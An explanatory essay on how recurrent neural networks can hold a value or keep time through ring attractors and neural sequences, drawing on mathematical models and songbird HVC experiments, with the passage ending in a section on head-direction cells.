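# Ring attractors and neural sequences in trained recurrent neural networks

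## Background: how a network can hold a value or keep time

A recurrent neural network (RNN) has units that feed back on one another, so its state carries information from one time step to the next. Neuroscientists build RNNs as models of brain circuits, and engineers train them on tasks that unfold in time. Many of these tasks depend mainly on one of two abilities. One is holding a value, such as the direction an animal faces in the dark, after the input that set it is gone. The other is keeping time, which requires the network's activity two seconds after a signal to differ in some usable way from its activity one second after.

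Theorists can build circuits by hand that hold a value or keep time. A ring attractor stores an angle as a localised bump of activity on a closed loop of units, and the bump can rest anywhere on the loop. In a neural sequence, units fire briefly one after another and together cover an interval of time. It is harder to determine whether training alone produces the same structures, and doing so requires some familiarity with the hand-built circuits and the mathematics behind them.

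### The network and its training

Each unit $i$ has an activation $x_i$ that changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j) + \sum_k B_{ik}\, u_k(t) + b_i .$$

The term $-x_i$ is a leak. Without other input, it makes the activation fall to 37% of its starting value in one time constant $\tau$. The function $f$ turns activation into a firing rate. A common choice is the threshold-linear function, which equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The recurrent weight $W_{ij}$, an entry of the matrix $W$, is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. The weights $B_{ik}$ scale the outside inputs $u_k$, and $b_i$ is a constant drive. A readout, usually a weighted sum $y = \sum_i C_i f(x_i)$, turns the activity into an output.

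Training starts from random weights. The experimenter runs the network through a trial and measures the gap between the readout and a target, often as a mean squared error. Each state depends on the previous one through the same $W$, so a trial of 500 steps is equivalent to a 500-layer feedforward network whose layers share their weights. Backpropagation through time applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first to calculate how much a small change in each weight would alter the error, summing that weight's effects across all the layers. An optimiser then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats over thousands of trials. The procedure does not specify rings or a firing order. Training is harder with long delays because the effect of an early state on a late error is a product with one factor per step, and a hundred factors of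 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003.

The leak makes memory difficult. In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2021) estimate that a single neuron can integrate its inputs over roughly 10 to 100 ms, while a circuit with the right feedback can do so over 1 to 100 seconds. A single unit that excites itself with weight $w$ shows how feedback lengthens memory. While its rate is positive, $\tau\, dx/dt = -(1-w)x$, so the activation decays with time constant $\tau/(1-w)$. If $\tau = 100$ ms, the time constant is 1 second at a weight of 0.9 and 10 seconds at 0.99. At exactly 1 the activation never decays, and at 1.01 it grows without limit.

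### Fixed points, cycles and continuous attractors

The list of all $N$ activations is the network's state, a point in a space of $N$ dimensions, and the equation assigns every such point a direction and a speed. A fixed point is a state that the network does not leave while its input stays constant. What happens after a small push away from it depends on the linearised dynamics. Near a fixed point $x^*$, a small deviation $\delta$ obeys

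$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = M\delta, \qquad M = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(-\mathbb{1} + W D\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes $f'(x_j^*)$. An eigenvector of $M$, the Jacobian matrix, is a direction that $M$ stretches or shrinks without turning. The factor is the eigenvalue $\lambda$, and a deviation along that direction changes as $e^{\lambda t}$. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, all small deviations die away and the fixed point is stable, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. A single positive real part is enough to spoil this: the marble now sits on a saddle and sooner or later rolls off. Imaginary parts add rotation, so the state spirals in or out. An eigenvalue close to zero means slowness, and at $-0.1$ per second a deviation takes ten seconds to fade to 37%.

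Two variables are enough to show the other kinds of attractor that matter for rings and sequences. Describe a point in the plane by its distance $r$ from the centre and its angle $\theta$, and let

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r(1-r), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega .$$

Any starting point other than the centre moves to the circle $r = 1$. If $\omega$ is not zero, the point then goes round the circle indefinitely, once every $2\pi/\omega$. This repeating closed path is called a limit cycle. After a small disturbance, the state returns to the circle, but it may be ahead of or behind where it would otherwise have been.

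With $\omega = 0$ every point on the circle is a fixed point, and the circle is a continuous attractor, meaning a continuous set of fixed points that draws nearby states in. The state behaves like a marble in the round groove of a ring-shaped cake tin. It rolls back if pushed up the wall, but stays in its new place if pushed along the groove. The eigenvalues at any point of the circle are $-1$ across the circle and $0$ along it. In *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026) give the general condition that the eigenvalues are zero along the attractor and have negative real parts in all other directions.

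In a population of neurons, the position along the groove usually appears as a bump of activity, in which one group of neighboring neurons is active and the rest are quiet. The location of the active group is the stored value.

### The ring model

The standard hand-built ring began as a model of visual cortex, where, as *Response retention and apparent motion effect in visual cortex models* recounts, it described a group of neurons that prefer different orientations of a stimulus. Give each unit a preferred angle $\theta$ and let the weight between two units depend only on the difference between their angles:

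$$W(\theta - \theta') = J_0 + J_1 \cos(\theta - \theta'), \qquad J_0 < 0,\; J_1 > 0 .$$

With $J_0 = -2$ and $J_1 = 4$, units with nearly the same preference excite each other with strength 2, the weight crosses zero at a separation of 60 degrees, and units on opposite sides of the ring inhibit each other with strength 6. For a large number of threshold-linear units under a uniform drive $I > 0$, the RNN equation becomes

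$$\tau \frac{\partial x(\theta,t)}{\partial t} = -x(\theta,t) + \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} W(\theta-\theta')\,[x(\theta',t)]_+ \, d\theta' + I ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is the firing rate.

The integral simplifies a great deal. Write $\bar r$ for the mean firing rate, and average the rates as arrows pointing in each unit's preferred direction, which gives an arrow of length $Z$ and angle $\varphi$. The recurrent input to the unit at $\theta$ is then $J_0 \bar r + J_1 Z \cos(\theta - \varphi)$. However ragged the activity, the ring feeds back a smooth cosine centred on the activity's average direction. At a fixed point the activation must equal this input plus $I$, so it has the form

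$$x(\theta) = a\left[\cos(\theta - \varphi) - \cos\theta_c\right],$$

and only the units within $\theta_c$ of the centre fire. *Mapping low-dimensional dynamics to high-dimensional neural activity* (2020) gives the same clipped cosine and notes that $J_1$ alone determines the width. Putting the shape back into the equation yields the condition

$$\frac{J_1}{2\pi}\left(\theta_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\theta_c\right) = 1 .$$

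At $J_1 = 4$ the solution is $\theta_c = 90$ degrees, a bump that covers half the ring, with a peak rate of $\pi I/|J_0|$. At $J_1 = 2$ the bump covers the whole ring. Below 2 the feedback is too weak to sustain a bump, and any unevenness in the activity flattens out.

The bump can rest at any angle because that condition does not depend on $\varphi$. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network*, prove this for any weights that depend only on the difference in angle. If a resting pattern is rotated by any amount and substituted into the equation, a change of variable in the integral recovers the original equation, so the rotated pattern also rests. A small rotation therefore meets no restoring force, and the linearised dynamics must have a zero eigenvalue in that direction, as *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack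 structure-function relationships* (2026) also derives. (Wang and Zhang's list of eigenvalues for the one-peaked bump omits the zero, although their rotation proof implies it.) For the ring with $J_0 = -2$ and $J_1 = 4$, the eigenvalues are 0 for rotation, $-0.56/\tau$ and $-1.44/\tau$ for changes in the bump's height and width, and $-1/\tau$ for every other distortion. After noise disturbs the bump, its shape therefore recovers within a few time constants, but any rotation remains.

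Those small rotations add up over time. Khona and Fiete give the variance of the drift along a ring of $N$ units as proportional to $T/N$ after a time $T$, so four times as many units halve the typical error. The argument also assumes a perfectly regular ring. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) showed in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* that a ring with few units usually has only a handful of resting angles unless $J_1$ is tuned exactly.

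### Setting the bump in motion

Now shift the cosine by an angle $\psi$, so that each unit sends its strongest excitation to units slightly further round the ring:

$$W_\psi(\theta-\theta') = J_0 + J_1\cos(\theta - \theta' - \psi) .$$

The feedback now peaks $\psi$ ahead of the bump. Activity builds up in front and decays behind, and the bump travels. Its speed follows in a few lines. Expanding the cosine gives

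$$W_\psi(\theta) = \widetilde W(\theta) - \tan\psi\; \widetilde W'(\theta), \qquad \widetilde W(\theta) = J_0 + J_1\cos\psi\,\cos\theta ,$$

where the prime means the derivative with respect to angle. The unshifted weights $\widetilde W$ have a resting bump $X(\theta)$, in which leak, feedback and drive cancel. Try the same shape moving at speed $v$, that is $x(\theta,t) = X(\theta - vt)$. The left side of the ring equation becomes $-\tau v X'$. On the right, everything that involves $\widetilde W$ cancels as it did at rest. The derivative term is left over, and because the recurrent input at rest equals $X - I$, with $I$ constant, that term contributes $-\tan\psi\, X'$. Equating the two sides,

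$$v = \frac{\tan\psi}{\tau} .$$

The result is exact. The moving bump has the same shape as a stationary bump in a ring with $J_1\cos\psi$ in place of $J_1$. A bump can exist only if $J_1\cos\psi$ exceeds 2, so a ring with $J_1 = 4$ loses its bump when the shift $\psi$ reaches 60 degrees.

For $\tau = 100$ ms and $\tan\psi = 0.1$, a shift of about 5.7 degrees, the peak moves at $\tan\psi/\tau = 1$ radian per second. This slight asymmetry in the weights produces a full turn that takes $2\pi$ seconds, about 6.3 s, which is more than sixty times the time constant of any unit in the network. With 100 evenly spaced units, the peak passes from one to the next every 63 ms.

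In *A theory of neural integration in the head-direction system*, Hahnloser, Xie and Seung derived this speed, $\tan\psi/\tau$, as an upper limit for a pair of rings with opposite shifts. While the head is still, the two rings' pushes cancel. A head turn raises the drive to one ring and lowers it to the other, and the bump reaches the limit when the weaker ring falls silent. Between those extremes, the bump's speed can follow the turning speed of the head, which makes the bump's position a running total of the turns so far. In *Learning Sparse Spatial Codes for Cognitive Mapping Inspired by Entorhinal-Hippocampal Neurocircuit*, Zeng, Li and Si (2019) used the same relation in a robot navigation model in which each unit has its own shift and $\tau$ is 10 ms.

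So a ring can produce a sequence as well as hold a memory. Each unit fires once per turn, in a fixed order, and the network follows a limit cycle. This requires asymmetric weights because, as Khona and Fiete note, rate networks of this simple type settle only into fixed points when their weights are symmetric. At $J_1 = 4$, each unit stays active for about half of every turn, or roughly 3 seconds. Narrowing the bump to a sixth of the ring, so that each unit fires for about a second, requires $J_1$ near 70 and much stronger inhibition.

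Small irregularities in the weights disrupt a moving state less than a stationary one. Suppose they add a ripple to the two-variable example, $d\theta/dt = \omega - \varepsilon\sin n\theta$. With $\omega = 0$, a ripple of any size destroys the continuum and leaves $n$ stable resting angles. With $\omega = 1$ radian per second and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the state still goes all the way round, and the period lengthens by only half a percent. Si, Romani and Tsodyks (2014), in *Continuous Attractor Network Model for Conjunctive Position-by-Velocity Tuning of Grid Cells*, found a comparable effect in simulation. They added random errors of 2% or 10% of the weight range to a network with moving bumps, and it still tracked a simulated animal's position, with errors of at most 16% of the spacing between firing fields. Timing noise still accumulates, and along a limit cycle the spread in arrival times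 grows as the square root of the elapsed time.

### The synfire chain

The moving bump is limited as a clock because it returns to where it started. In the 6.3-second ring, the activity is identical at 1 second and 7.3 seconds, so no readout can distinguish the two times.

Frölich, Marković and Kiebel (2021), in *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference*, describe a synfire chain as a series of groups of excitatory neurons, each projecting forward to the next. When the neurons in one group fire together, they trigger the next group one synaptic delay later, so activity travels from the first group to the last. In its pure form, the chain has no feedback connections. Recordings from singing birds are the best-known evidence for something of this kind in a brain.

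Unlike a ring's memory, a chain's memory can't be diagnosed from its eigenvalues alone. In a line of leaky linear units, each exciting only the next with weight 1, a brief kick to the first unit makes the activation of unit $k$ follow $(t/\tau)^{k-1}e^{-t/\tau}/(k-1)!$. This peaks at $(k-1)\tau$, so with $\tau = 100$ ms the tenth unit peaks after 0.9 s. Yet every eigenvalue of this network is $-1/\tau$, which corresponds to a decay time of only 100 ms. The memory lasts longer because each unit passes activity to the next. In this linear version, each response is also wider than the one before, and a real chain relies on thresholds and synchronous firing to limit this spread.

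The two weight matrices also look different when the units are sorted by firing order. The chain's matrix has only a strip of excitation one step off the diagonal. The moving ring's matrix has a broad excitatory band shifted to one side of the diagonal, inhibition further out, and excitation in one corner, where the last units feed the first. Connecting the end of a chain to its start forms a loop, in which a volley that would otherwise die out can circulate.

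### When a trained network has developed a ring or a chain

We can reasonably say that training has produced a ring attractor or a neural sequence only if the network's activity, wiring and response to perturbation all support that conclusion. The network should also fail the same tests before training, when its weights are still random.

Activity is the easiest evidence to obtain and the easiest to misread. For a ring, the states should lie on a closed loop, and a bump of activity should persist when the input no longer carries information about the angle. For a chain, the same units should fire in the same order on every trial after a brief trigger, without a changing input driving them. Even a clean bump does not establish the mechanism. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes a model in which two pairs of oscillators store a heading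 in their relative phase. The model's population activity, smoothed over time, is a stable bump on a ring, even though the model has no continuous attractor.

Khona and Fiete treat wiring as strong support for an attractor but neither necessary nor sufficient. For brains, that caution is partly practical, since few circuits have complete wiring diagrams. A trained network's weights are all known, so it is fair to expect more evidence from them. They need not form a neat cosine, but sorting the units by preferred angle or firing time, or some calculation on $W$, should reveal the connections that let the network hold a value or keep time. The strength of the weights matters as well as their pattern. A ring with perfect cosine weights but $J_1 = 1.5$ loses its bump in under half a second when $\tau$ is 100 ms.

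Perturbing the network tests whether those connections cause the activity. A ring attractor should retain a rotation of its bump but recover from a deformation, and Chen and colleagues recommend using this difference to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart in recordings. Cutting connections should also have predictable effects. In a network trained to track heading, *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) reports that removing the output of the units that push the bump clockwise impaired clockwise rotation and sped up counterclockwise rotation. In a chain, if one group is silenced as the volley arrives, every later group should stay quiet until the next trigger. A ring under steady drive should instead form a new bump, at an arbitrary angle, after all its activity is briefly silenced.

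## The songbird's song clock: a chain of neurons in the nucleus HVC

An adult male zebra finch sings a single courtship song, which it learned by imitation. The song begins with a few introductory notes, followed by the motif, a fixed series of syllables lasting 0.5 to 1 second. The bird often sings the motif several times in a row. Each syllable lasts about 100 ms, and the sound within it can change in 10 ms. The timing varies by only about 1% between renditions. A motif lasts too long for a single neuron to time, so a circuit has to do it.

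The main candidate for the song clock is HVC (now a full name, not an abbreviation), a nucleus in the forebrain. One class of HVC neuron sends axons to the motor nucleus RA (the robust nucleus of the arcopallium), which controls the muscles used for singing and breathing. Another class projects to Area X, in the basal ganglia. Local interneurons inhibit both classes.

### One burst per song

Hahnloser, Kozhevnikov and Fee (2002), in *An ultra-sparse code underlies the generation of neural sequences in a songbird*, recorded from single HVC neurons while birds sang. To find out which ones projected to RA, they stimulated RA electrically and looked for spikes travelling back up the axons. They identified 16 such neurons in three birds, and all were practically silent when the bird was awake and not vocalising. During the motif each fired at most one burst, about 6 ms long and containing four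 or five spikes. The burst came at the same moment of every rendition, with a jitter of 0.66 ms. Different neurons burst at different moments, which had no obvious relation to where syllables began or ended. (Three neurons skipped the song and burst during calls instead.)

Each RA neuron, by contrast, fires about ten bursts per motif, so roughly 12% of RA neurons are active at any instant. Hahnloser and colleagues proposed that the HVC neurons act as a clock and that the synapses from HVC to RA store the song. This arrangement would make errors easy to correct. If the sound is wrong 300 ms into the motif, the bird could fix it by changing only the synapses from the HVC neurons that fire at about that point, without altering the rest of the song.

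Sixteen neurons are a small sample, since it would take about 170 consecutive bursts of 6 ms to fill one second. Recordings from sleeping birds, whose HVC neurons fire similar bursts, give some further support. The experimenters recorded 26 pairs of RA-projecting neurons, both neurons in a pair at the same time. Nine of the pairs fired at consistent lags, which were spread over several hundred milliseconds, and only one of those nine fired together.

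So HVC produces a neural sequence, but it need not be a synfire chain. Another brain area could be triggering each burst in turn, or the neurons could be responding one by one to a shared signal.

### Slowing the song by cooling HVC

Neural processes slow down in the cold, so cooling one brain area at a time can show which one sets the tempo. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) cooled HVC on both sides of the brain with a small thermoelectric device. All ten birds sang more slowly, with motifs 17% to 45% longer, but the sounds themselves barely changed. Over the first 6.5 °C of cooling, the motif lengthened by an average of 2.8% per degree.

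The detail inside syllables, the intervals between syllable onsets and the intervals between motifs all lengthened by about 3% per degree of cooling. If a breathing circuit outside HVC had independently set when each syllable began, the syllables would have lengthened but the intervals between their onsets would have stayed the same.

In four birds, cooling RA by as much as 10 °C slowed the song only slightly. The probe also cooled HVC about 30% as much as RA, which accounts for all of the slowing. The cooling did affect RA's neurons, reducing their spontaneous firing rate by a factor of 2.5 in anaesthetised birds.

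A chain easily explains these results. Suppose each link takes 5 ms and HVC is 5 °C colder than normal. At 2.8% per degree, each link takes 0.7 ms longer, so a hundred links add 70 ms to a half-second song. Smaller temperature changes seem to occur naturally every day. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that a male's brain warms up when a female appears, and that this warming largely explains why he sings faster.

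Cooling HVC in only one hemisphere slowed the song less than cooling both sides did, and the slowing was uneven. With only the left HVC cooled, 71% of song elements did not stretch significantly, compared with 43% when only the right was cooled and 14% when both were. Elements that stretched less than average under left cooling tended to stretch more under right cooling, which would not be expected if a single unbroken chain on one side of the brain controlled the timing. Long and Fee concluded that control of the timing may switch between the hemispheres within a motif.

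### Recording from inside the neurons

HVC could also produce a sequence without a chain. If inhibition falls gradually during a syllable and some neurons are more excitable than others, the most excitable neuron reaches threshold first, the next one a little later, and so on, even though none of them excites its successor. A slower fall in inhibition would slow the song, so the cooling results are compatible with this account too.

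A ramp should slowly raise a neuron's membrane potential before it fires, whereas a chain should leave the potential flat until the preceding group fires. Long, Jin and Fee (2010), in *Support for a synaptic chain model of neuronal sequence generation*, built a 1.6-gram motorised device to hold a fine electrode inside a neuron while the bird moved and sang. They recorded 28 HVC neurons in 12 birds. Thirteen of the neurons projected to RA, and seven of those burst during the motif.

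In these seven neurons, the average potential changed by 0.3 mV between 100 ms and 10 ms before the burst, which was indistinguishable from no change. Then, within the last 5 ms, it jumped by about 10 mV.

Injecting current tested this more directly. A steady inhibitory current of 0.5 nA lowered the potential by about 10 mV. If a neuron had been climbing towards threshold at 10 mV per 100 ms, this should have delayed its burst by about 100 ms. In the three neurons that Long and colleagues held long enough to test, the burst began only 2.6 ms late on average and its midpoint moved by less than 1 ms, although the number of spikes changed. The sample is small, and the test assumes that current injected at the cell body reaches the part of the neuron that generates the burst. Still, the flat potential and the nearly fixed timing are both hard to reconcile with a ramp.

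The same experiments suggest how a chain could stay precise over so many links. Each burst sits on a broad depolarisation of about 10 ms, which the experimenters attribute to a calcium spike, an all-or-none event with much the same shape whatever triggers it. In sleeping birds, a drug that blocks the relevant calcium channels lengthened the average gap between bursts from 18 to 172 seconds, and a drug that enhances them shortened it to 2 seconds. If each link responds in much the same way every time, small distortions should not build up. When the team simulated a chain of 70 groups of 30 neurons without the calcium mechanism, the bursts tended to spread out and travel at uneven speeds.

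### Could the sequence run through a loop?

The sudden jump before each burst shows that a strong input arrives, but not where it comes from. A loop runs from HVC through RA, the brainstem and a thalamic nucleus called Uva, then back to HVC. Poole, Markowitz and Gardner (2012), in *The Song Must Go On*, pointed out that such a loop could also explain the cooling results. Signals from Uva might determine which HVC neurons fire next. If cold HVC neurons respond late, the delay travels around the loop and postpones Uva's next signal.

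Long and Fee had already argued that a loop cycling at every burst would also slow when RA was cooled, since RA is part of it. They allowed that a slower loop might detect the end of one syllable, start the next and realign the two hemispheres. Canaries provide some evidence for a loop. In *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* (2013), a study of seven male canaries, cooling HVC by up to 5 °C stretched syllables, but further cooling broke many of them into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* (2015) reproduced the breakage with a loop through Uva and argued that a purely top-down model could not.

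In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested the loop by switching parts of it on and off with light. When they silenced Uva in the middle of a motif, the bird still finished it but was less likely to begin another. When they blocked the release of transmitter from Uva's axons, the birds often failed to start the motif, but once they started, they sang all of it accurately. Destroying HVC's three other main inputs caused only a temporary decline in song quality.

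Uva therefore seems to be needed to start the song but to have little role in moving from one syllable to the next. The evidence from lesions is weaker than the evidence from silencing. Birds that lost nearly 90% of Uva sang the motif again within about a week. Birds with complete lesions did not, but their lesions also damaged the surrounding thalamus. Uva also stays active throughout the motif, and Trusel and colleagues suggest that it may help synchronize the two hemispheres.

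Exciting HVC itself with a flash of 10 to 50 ms cut the song short on 87% of trials, and the bird often went back to the beginning, whichever syllable it had reached. The median pause before the restart was 136 ms. Exciting RA also stopped the song, but restarts were rarer and slower, which fits with RA receiving the sequence from elsewhere.

### What pushes the activity forward

Even if the sequence arises inside HVC, its neurons might not form a classical synfire chain. Cannon, Kopell and colleagues noted in *Neural Sequence Generation Using Spatiotemporal Patterns of Inhibition* (2015) that nobody had directly observed one there. They also cited recordings in which RA-projecting neurons received excitation at several points in the song but fired only when that excitation coincided with a pause in inhibition.

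In their model, each excitatory neuron projects to exactly one neuron in the next group, forming parallel strands with no cross-links. The strands spiral repeatedly through five zones, and all neurons in a zone share the same inhibition. Each volley triggers inhibition that is still fading when activity returns to the zone. This shared, fading inhibition synchronizes the strands, whereas converging excitation synchronizes the neurons in a synfire chain. Feedforward excitation still sets the firing order, so the model challenges the usual explanation of precise timing more than the idea of a chain.

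The anatomy supports a mixture of the two. *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network* (2017) traced the axons of RA-projecting neurons with electron microscopy. Close to the cell body, these axons contacted almost only inhibitory interneurons. Further away, most targets were excitatory, and about half of those were other RA-projecting neurons. Egger, Tupikov and colleagues (2020), in *Local axonal conduction shapes the spatiotemporal properties of neural sequence*, found that slow conduction along these axons typically adds 1 to 7.5 ms per link, so these delays may make up a good part of the clock's time.

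However, long-range links cannot all be essential. When Poole and colleagues cut HVC in half on both sides of the brain, the song slowed and became more variable, then recovered within days. A chain could survive this cut if it has many redundant neurons spread across the nucleus. The team estimates that about 100 projection neurons are available for every 5 to 10 ms of song.

The neurons that project to Area X also seem to help produce the song. Long and colleagues had set them aside because earlier work found that destroying them left adult song intact. But when Trusel and colleagues excited only these neurons, the song stopped and restarted as quickly as when they excited all of HVC. Blocking the neurons' transmitter release made birds break off their motifs early, and the effect was stronger when more neurons carried the blocking toxin. Recordings in brain slices showed that X-projecting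 neurons often excite RA-projecting neurons directly but rarely excite each other. The team explains the earlier result by proposing that the circuit tolerates moderate losses.

They propose that activity passes back and forth between the two classes as it moves along. Their model, based on this idea, arranges both classes and the local interneurons along a line. Connection strength falls with distance and is equal in both directions, so the excitatory wiring does not favour forward movement. By contrast, *Sequences from STDP and Heterosynaptic Competition* (2010) describes synaptic chains by their directional weights, with activity flowing along the connections.

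In the symmetric model, inhibition provides the push. Interneurons respond after the excitatory neurons, so the inhibited region trails behind the active one. Neurons behind the active region are therefore more strongly inhibited than those ahead, and activity can spread only forwards. Two equations give the gist. Let $p$ be the centre of the excitatory bump and $q$ the centre of inhibition, which follows with time constant $\tau_I$. Suppose inhibition pushes the bump away with a strength $k$ that fades when the two are more than a distance $a$ or so apart:

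$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{p-q}{\tau_I}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = k\,(p-q)\,e^{-(p-q)^2/2a^2} .$$

When $k\tau_I$ is less than 1, inhibition catches up and the bump comes to rest. When it is greater than 1, any small lag grows until it reaches $s = a\sqrt{2\ln(k\tau_I)}$, and the bump then travels at speed $s/\tau_I$. A negative lag grows in the same way and sends the bump backwards. The song runs forwards because activity always starts at the same end.

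This is consistent with the rule that simple rate networks with symmetric weights settle into fixed points, because the model's full weight matrix is not symmetric. The model is symmetric only in the sense that neurons ahead and behind receive equal weights. An excitatory neuron excites an interneuron that inhibits it in return, and those two weights have opposite signs.

The model also explains the restarts. Exciting many neurons strongly at once triggers global inhibition, which stops the sequence. A separate group of neurons, active just before the song and suppressed during it, can then fire and restart the sequence if Uva's input is still present.

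The model leaves out connections between RA-projecting neurons because paired recordings found few of them. This assumption looks doubtful because the electron microscopy study, which also found few such connections near the cell body, found many farther away.

Other recent models keep those connections. *Model of the HVC neural network as a song motor* (Xia and Abarbanel, 2024) links RA-projecting neurons directly and starts the sequence with a midbrain signal that briefly silences interneurons. *Biophysical network modeling of temporal and stereotyped sequence propagation of neural activity* (Bou Diab, Chammas and Daou, 2025) simulates 220 neurons in 20 successive microcircuits. RA-projecting neurons again excite one another in order, and X-projecting neurons excite only interneurons. That restriction conflicts with the direct excitation that Trusel and colleagues measured, so the models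 differ in which synapses carry the song from one moment to the next.

### How a chain can grow from local rules

A chain is harder to grow than to design, because changes in a synapse can depend only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens when the order is reversed. STDP alone destroys chains, although it seems ideal for building them.

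Waddington, Appleby and colleagues (2012), in *Triphasic spike-timing-dependent plasticity organizes networks to produce robust sequences of neural activity*, explain why using an example with three neurons. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2, which excites neuron 3. Neuron 1 always fires before neuron 3, so the direct synapse from 1 to 3 also strengthens. Eventually neuron 1 can trigger neuron 3 directly, and neurons 2 and 3 fire together. In their simulation, a ten-neuron chain collapsed in this way within 50 seconds.

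Jun and Jin (2007), in *Development of Neural Circuitry for Precise Temporal Sequences through Spontaneous Activity*, had prevented the collapse by making synapses compete. Their network of 1,000 neurons starts with random connections, 90% of them silent, and every neuron fires spontaneously about once in ten seconds. Every two seconds an outside input makes ten "training" neurons fire together. The chain then grows as follows:

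1. Some other neurons happen to fire just after the training neurons, and STDP strengthens the synapses onto them.
2. A neuron that already receives several of these synapses is more likely to fire at the right moment, so it gains still more. The training neurons converge on the same few targets.
3. Once a neuron has ten very strong outgoing synapses, it loses all its others. Without this limit, the training neurons would end up driving the entire network.
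4. The newly recruited neurons now fire reliably after each outside input, and they recruit a further group in the same way.

After 200,000 trials, or more than four and a half days of simulated time, 443 neurons had joined a chain of 67 groups. Of the 4,410 strongest connections, 78% pointed forwards, 20% linked neurons in the same group and 2% pointed backwards.

Waddington and colleagues objected that a strict limit on connections may be doing most of the work, since even random recruitment could then build a stable chain. They replaced the limit with a different timing rule:

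$$\Delta w = A\left[1 - \frac{(\Delta t - \alpha)^2}{\alpha^2}\right] e^{-|\Delta t - \alpha|/\alpha} .$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the delay between the sending neuron's firing and the receiving neuron's, $A$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ sets the width of the timing window. Suppose one link of the chain takes $1.5\alpha$. A synapse to the next neuron then changes by $+0.45A$ on each pass. A synapse that skips one neuron spans $3\alpha$ and changes by $-0.41A$, so the shortcut that caused the collapse weakens. Growing a stable chain from scratch also required suppressing the spontaneous firing of neurons that had already joined the chain.

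Okubo, Mackevicius and colleagues (2015) reported in *Growth and splitting of neural sequences in songbird vocal development* that the sequences in HVC grow and split as young birds acquire new syllables. These later recordings challenge the models' account of development, because Jun and Jin assumed that the chain forms before the bird starts learning to sing.

External stimulation can also set the order of the sequence. Maes, Barahona and Clopath (2020), in *Learning spatiotemporal signals using a recurrent spiking network that discretizes time*, stimulated 30 clusters of 80 excitatory neurons in turn, for 10 ms each with 5 ms gaps. STDP strengthened the connections within each cluster and from each cluster to the next, while a cap on total incoming weight made connections compete. The network then cycled through the clusters by itself in about 450 ms, and separate readout neurons learned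 to use this clock to produce patterns. Because the last cluster excites the first, the clock repeats like a moving bump on a ring, and its activity does not distinguish one lap from the next.

In *Learning sequence timing and control of replay speed*, Lober, Bouhadjar and colleagues (2026) added a way to learn durations and change the tempo afterwards. They trained spiking networks on an eight-note melody. To make a note last longer, they repeated it during training, and the network learned to use a different group of neurons for each repetition. Longer notes therefore took up more of the chain, and the active group indicated the time since the start.

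During replay, each group leaves the next one partly depolarised for about 100 ms. An oscillating input to the whole network then brings those neurons to threshold, and over a wide range of frequencies each cycle advances the sequence by one group. A sequence of $C$ groups advancing at $f$ groups per second lasts roughly $(C-1)/f$ seconds. The speed ranged from about 10 to 70 groups per second, so a chain of eight could take from 0.1 to 0.7 seconds without relearning, and a chain of 24 up to 2.3 seconds. A constant input could also set the speed, but slow replay then required very fine tuning and tolerated less noise.

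### What a trained network would have to show

An HVC neuron that projects to RA is active for around 1% of the motif. In a trained network with a comparable clock, each unit should fire once, for a similarly small fraction of the interval. Units that peak at different times are therefore weak evidence of such a clock.

The current-injection experiment has a simple equivalent in an RNN, where every input to every unit can be inspected. If the units form a chain, the input to each one should stay nearly flat until its predecessors fire, and adding a small constant to that input should change the height of the unit's peak without shifting its timing much. If the peak shifts by a large part of the interval, the unit is probably driven by a ramping input.

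A useful imitation of the cooling experiment slows only some of the units, such as those that fire in the middle third of the sequence. Slowing all of them would not test for a chain, because with constant inputs and a single time constant $\tau$ for all units, doubling $\tau$ doubles every duration whatever the mechanism. In a chain, the middle third should stretch, and the later units should fire late but at their normal pace. If the later units still fire on schedule, something other than the chain is timing them.

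In the symmetric HVC model, the excitatory weights, sorted by position, form an even band around the diagonal of the weight matrix, much as in a resting ring attractor. Only the inhibitory connections and their delay would show that the network produces a sequence, so someone looking for a chain in the excitatory weights alone could mistake the network for one that holds a memory.

Even a network that passed all these tests would resemble HVC only in its final circuit, not in how it learned. Backpropagation through time adjusts each weight using errors from later moments and from other parts of the network, and as Maes and colleagues point out, that information isn't available to a biological synapse.

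## Head direction: a network trained to track its heading grows a ring

A head direction cell fires when an animal's head points in one particular direction, wherever the animal is in the room. Each cell has its own preferred direction, and together the cells cover the full circle. Researchers have recorded them in several parts of the rodent brain, including the thalamus. The cells keep their tuning in the dark, so the brain must be able to update its estimate of the animal's heading by adding up turns.

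Only the connections between cells matter in the ring model, so the rodent cells don't need to lie in a ring, and they don't. The fruit fly's compass neurons do form a physical ring, sending branches into a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body, where a single bump of activity moves round as the fly turns. Shifter neurons, which also branch in the nearby protocerebral bridge, move the bump. Those on one side of the bridge respond to clockwise turns and those on the other to counterclockwise turns. Each group excites compass neurons slightly further round in its own direction.

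In 2017 Kim and colleagues used calcium imaging and light-controlled stimulation to infer that compass neurons excite their neighbours on the ring and inhibit the rest. They measured the net effect of the connections without tracing individual synapses. That year Green and colleagues found that inhibiting the shifter neurons impaired the fly's tracking of its heading. Later electron-microscope maps traced the loop between compass and shifter neurons synapse by synapse.

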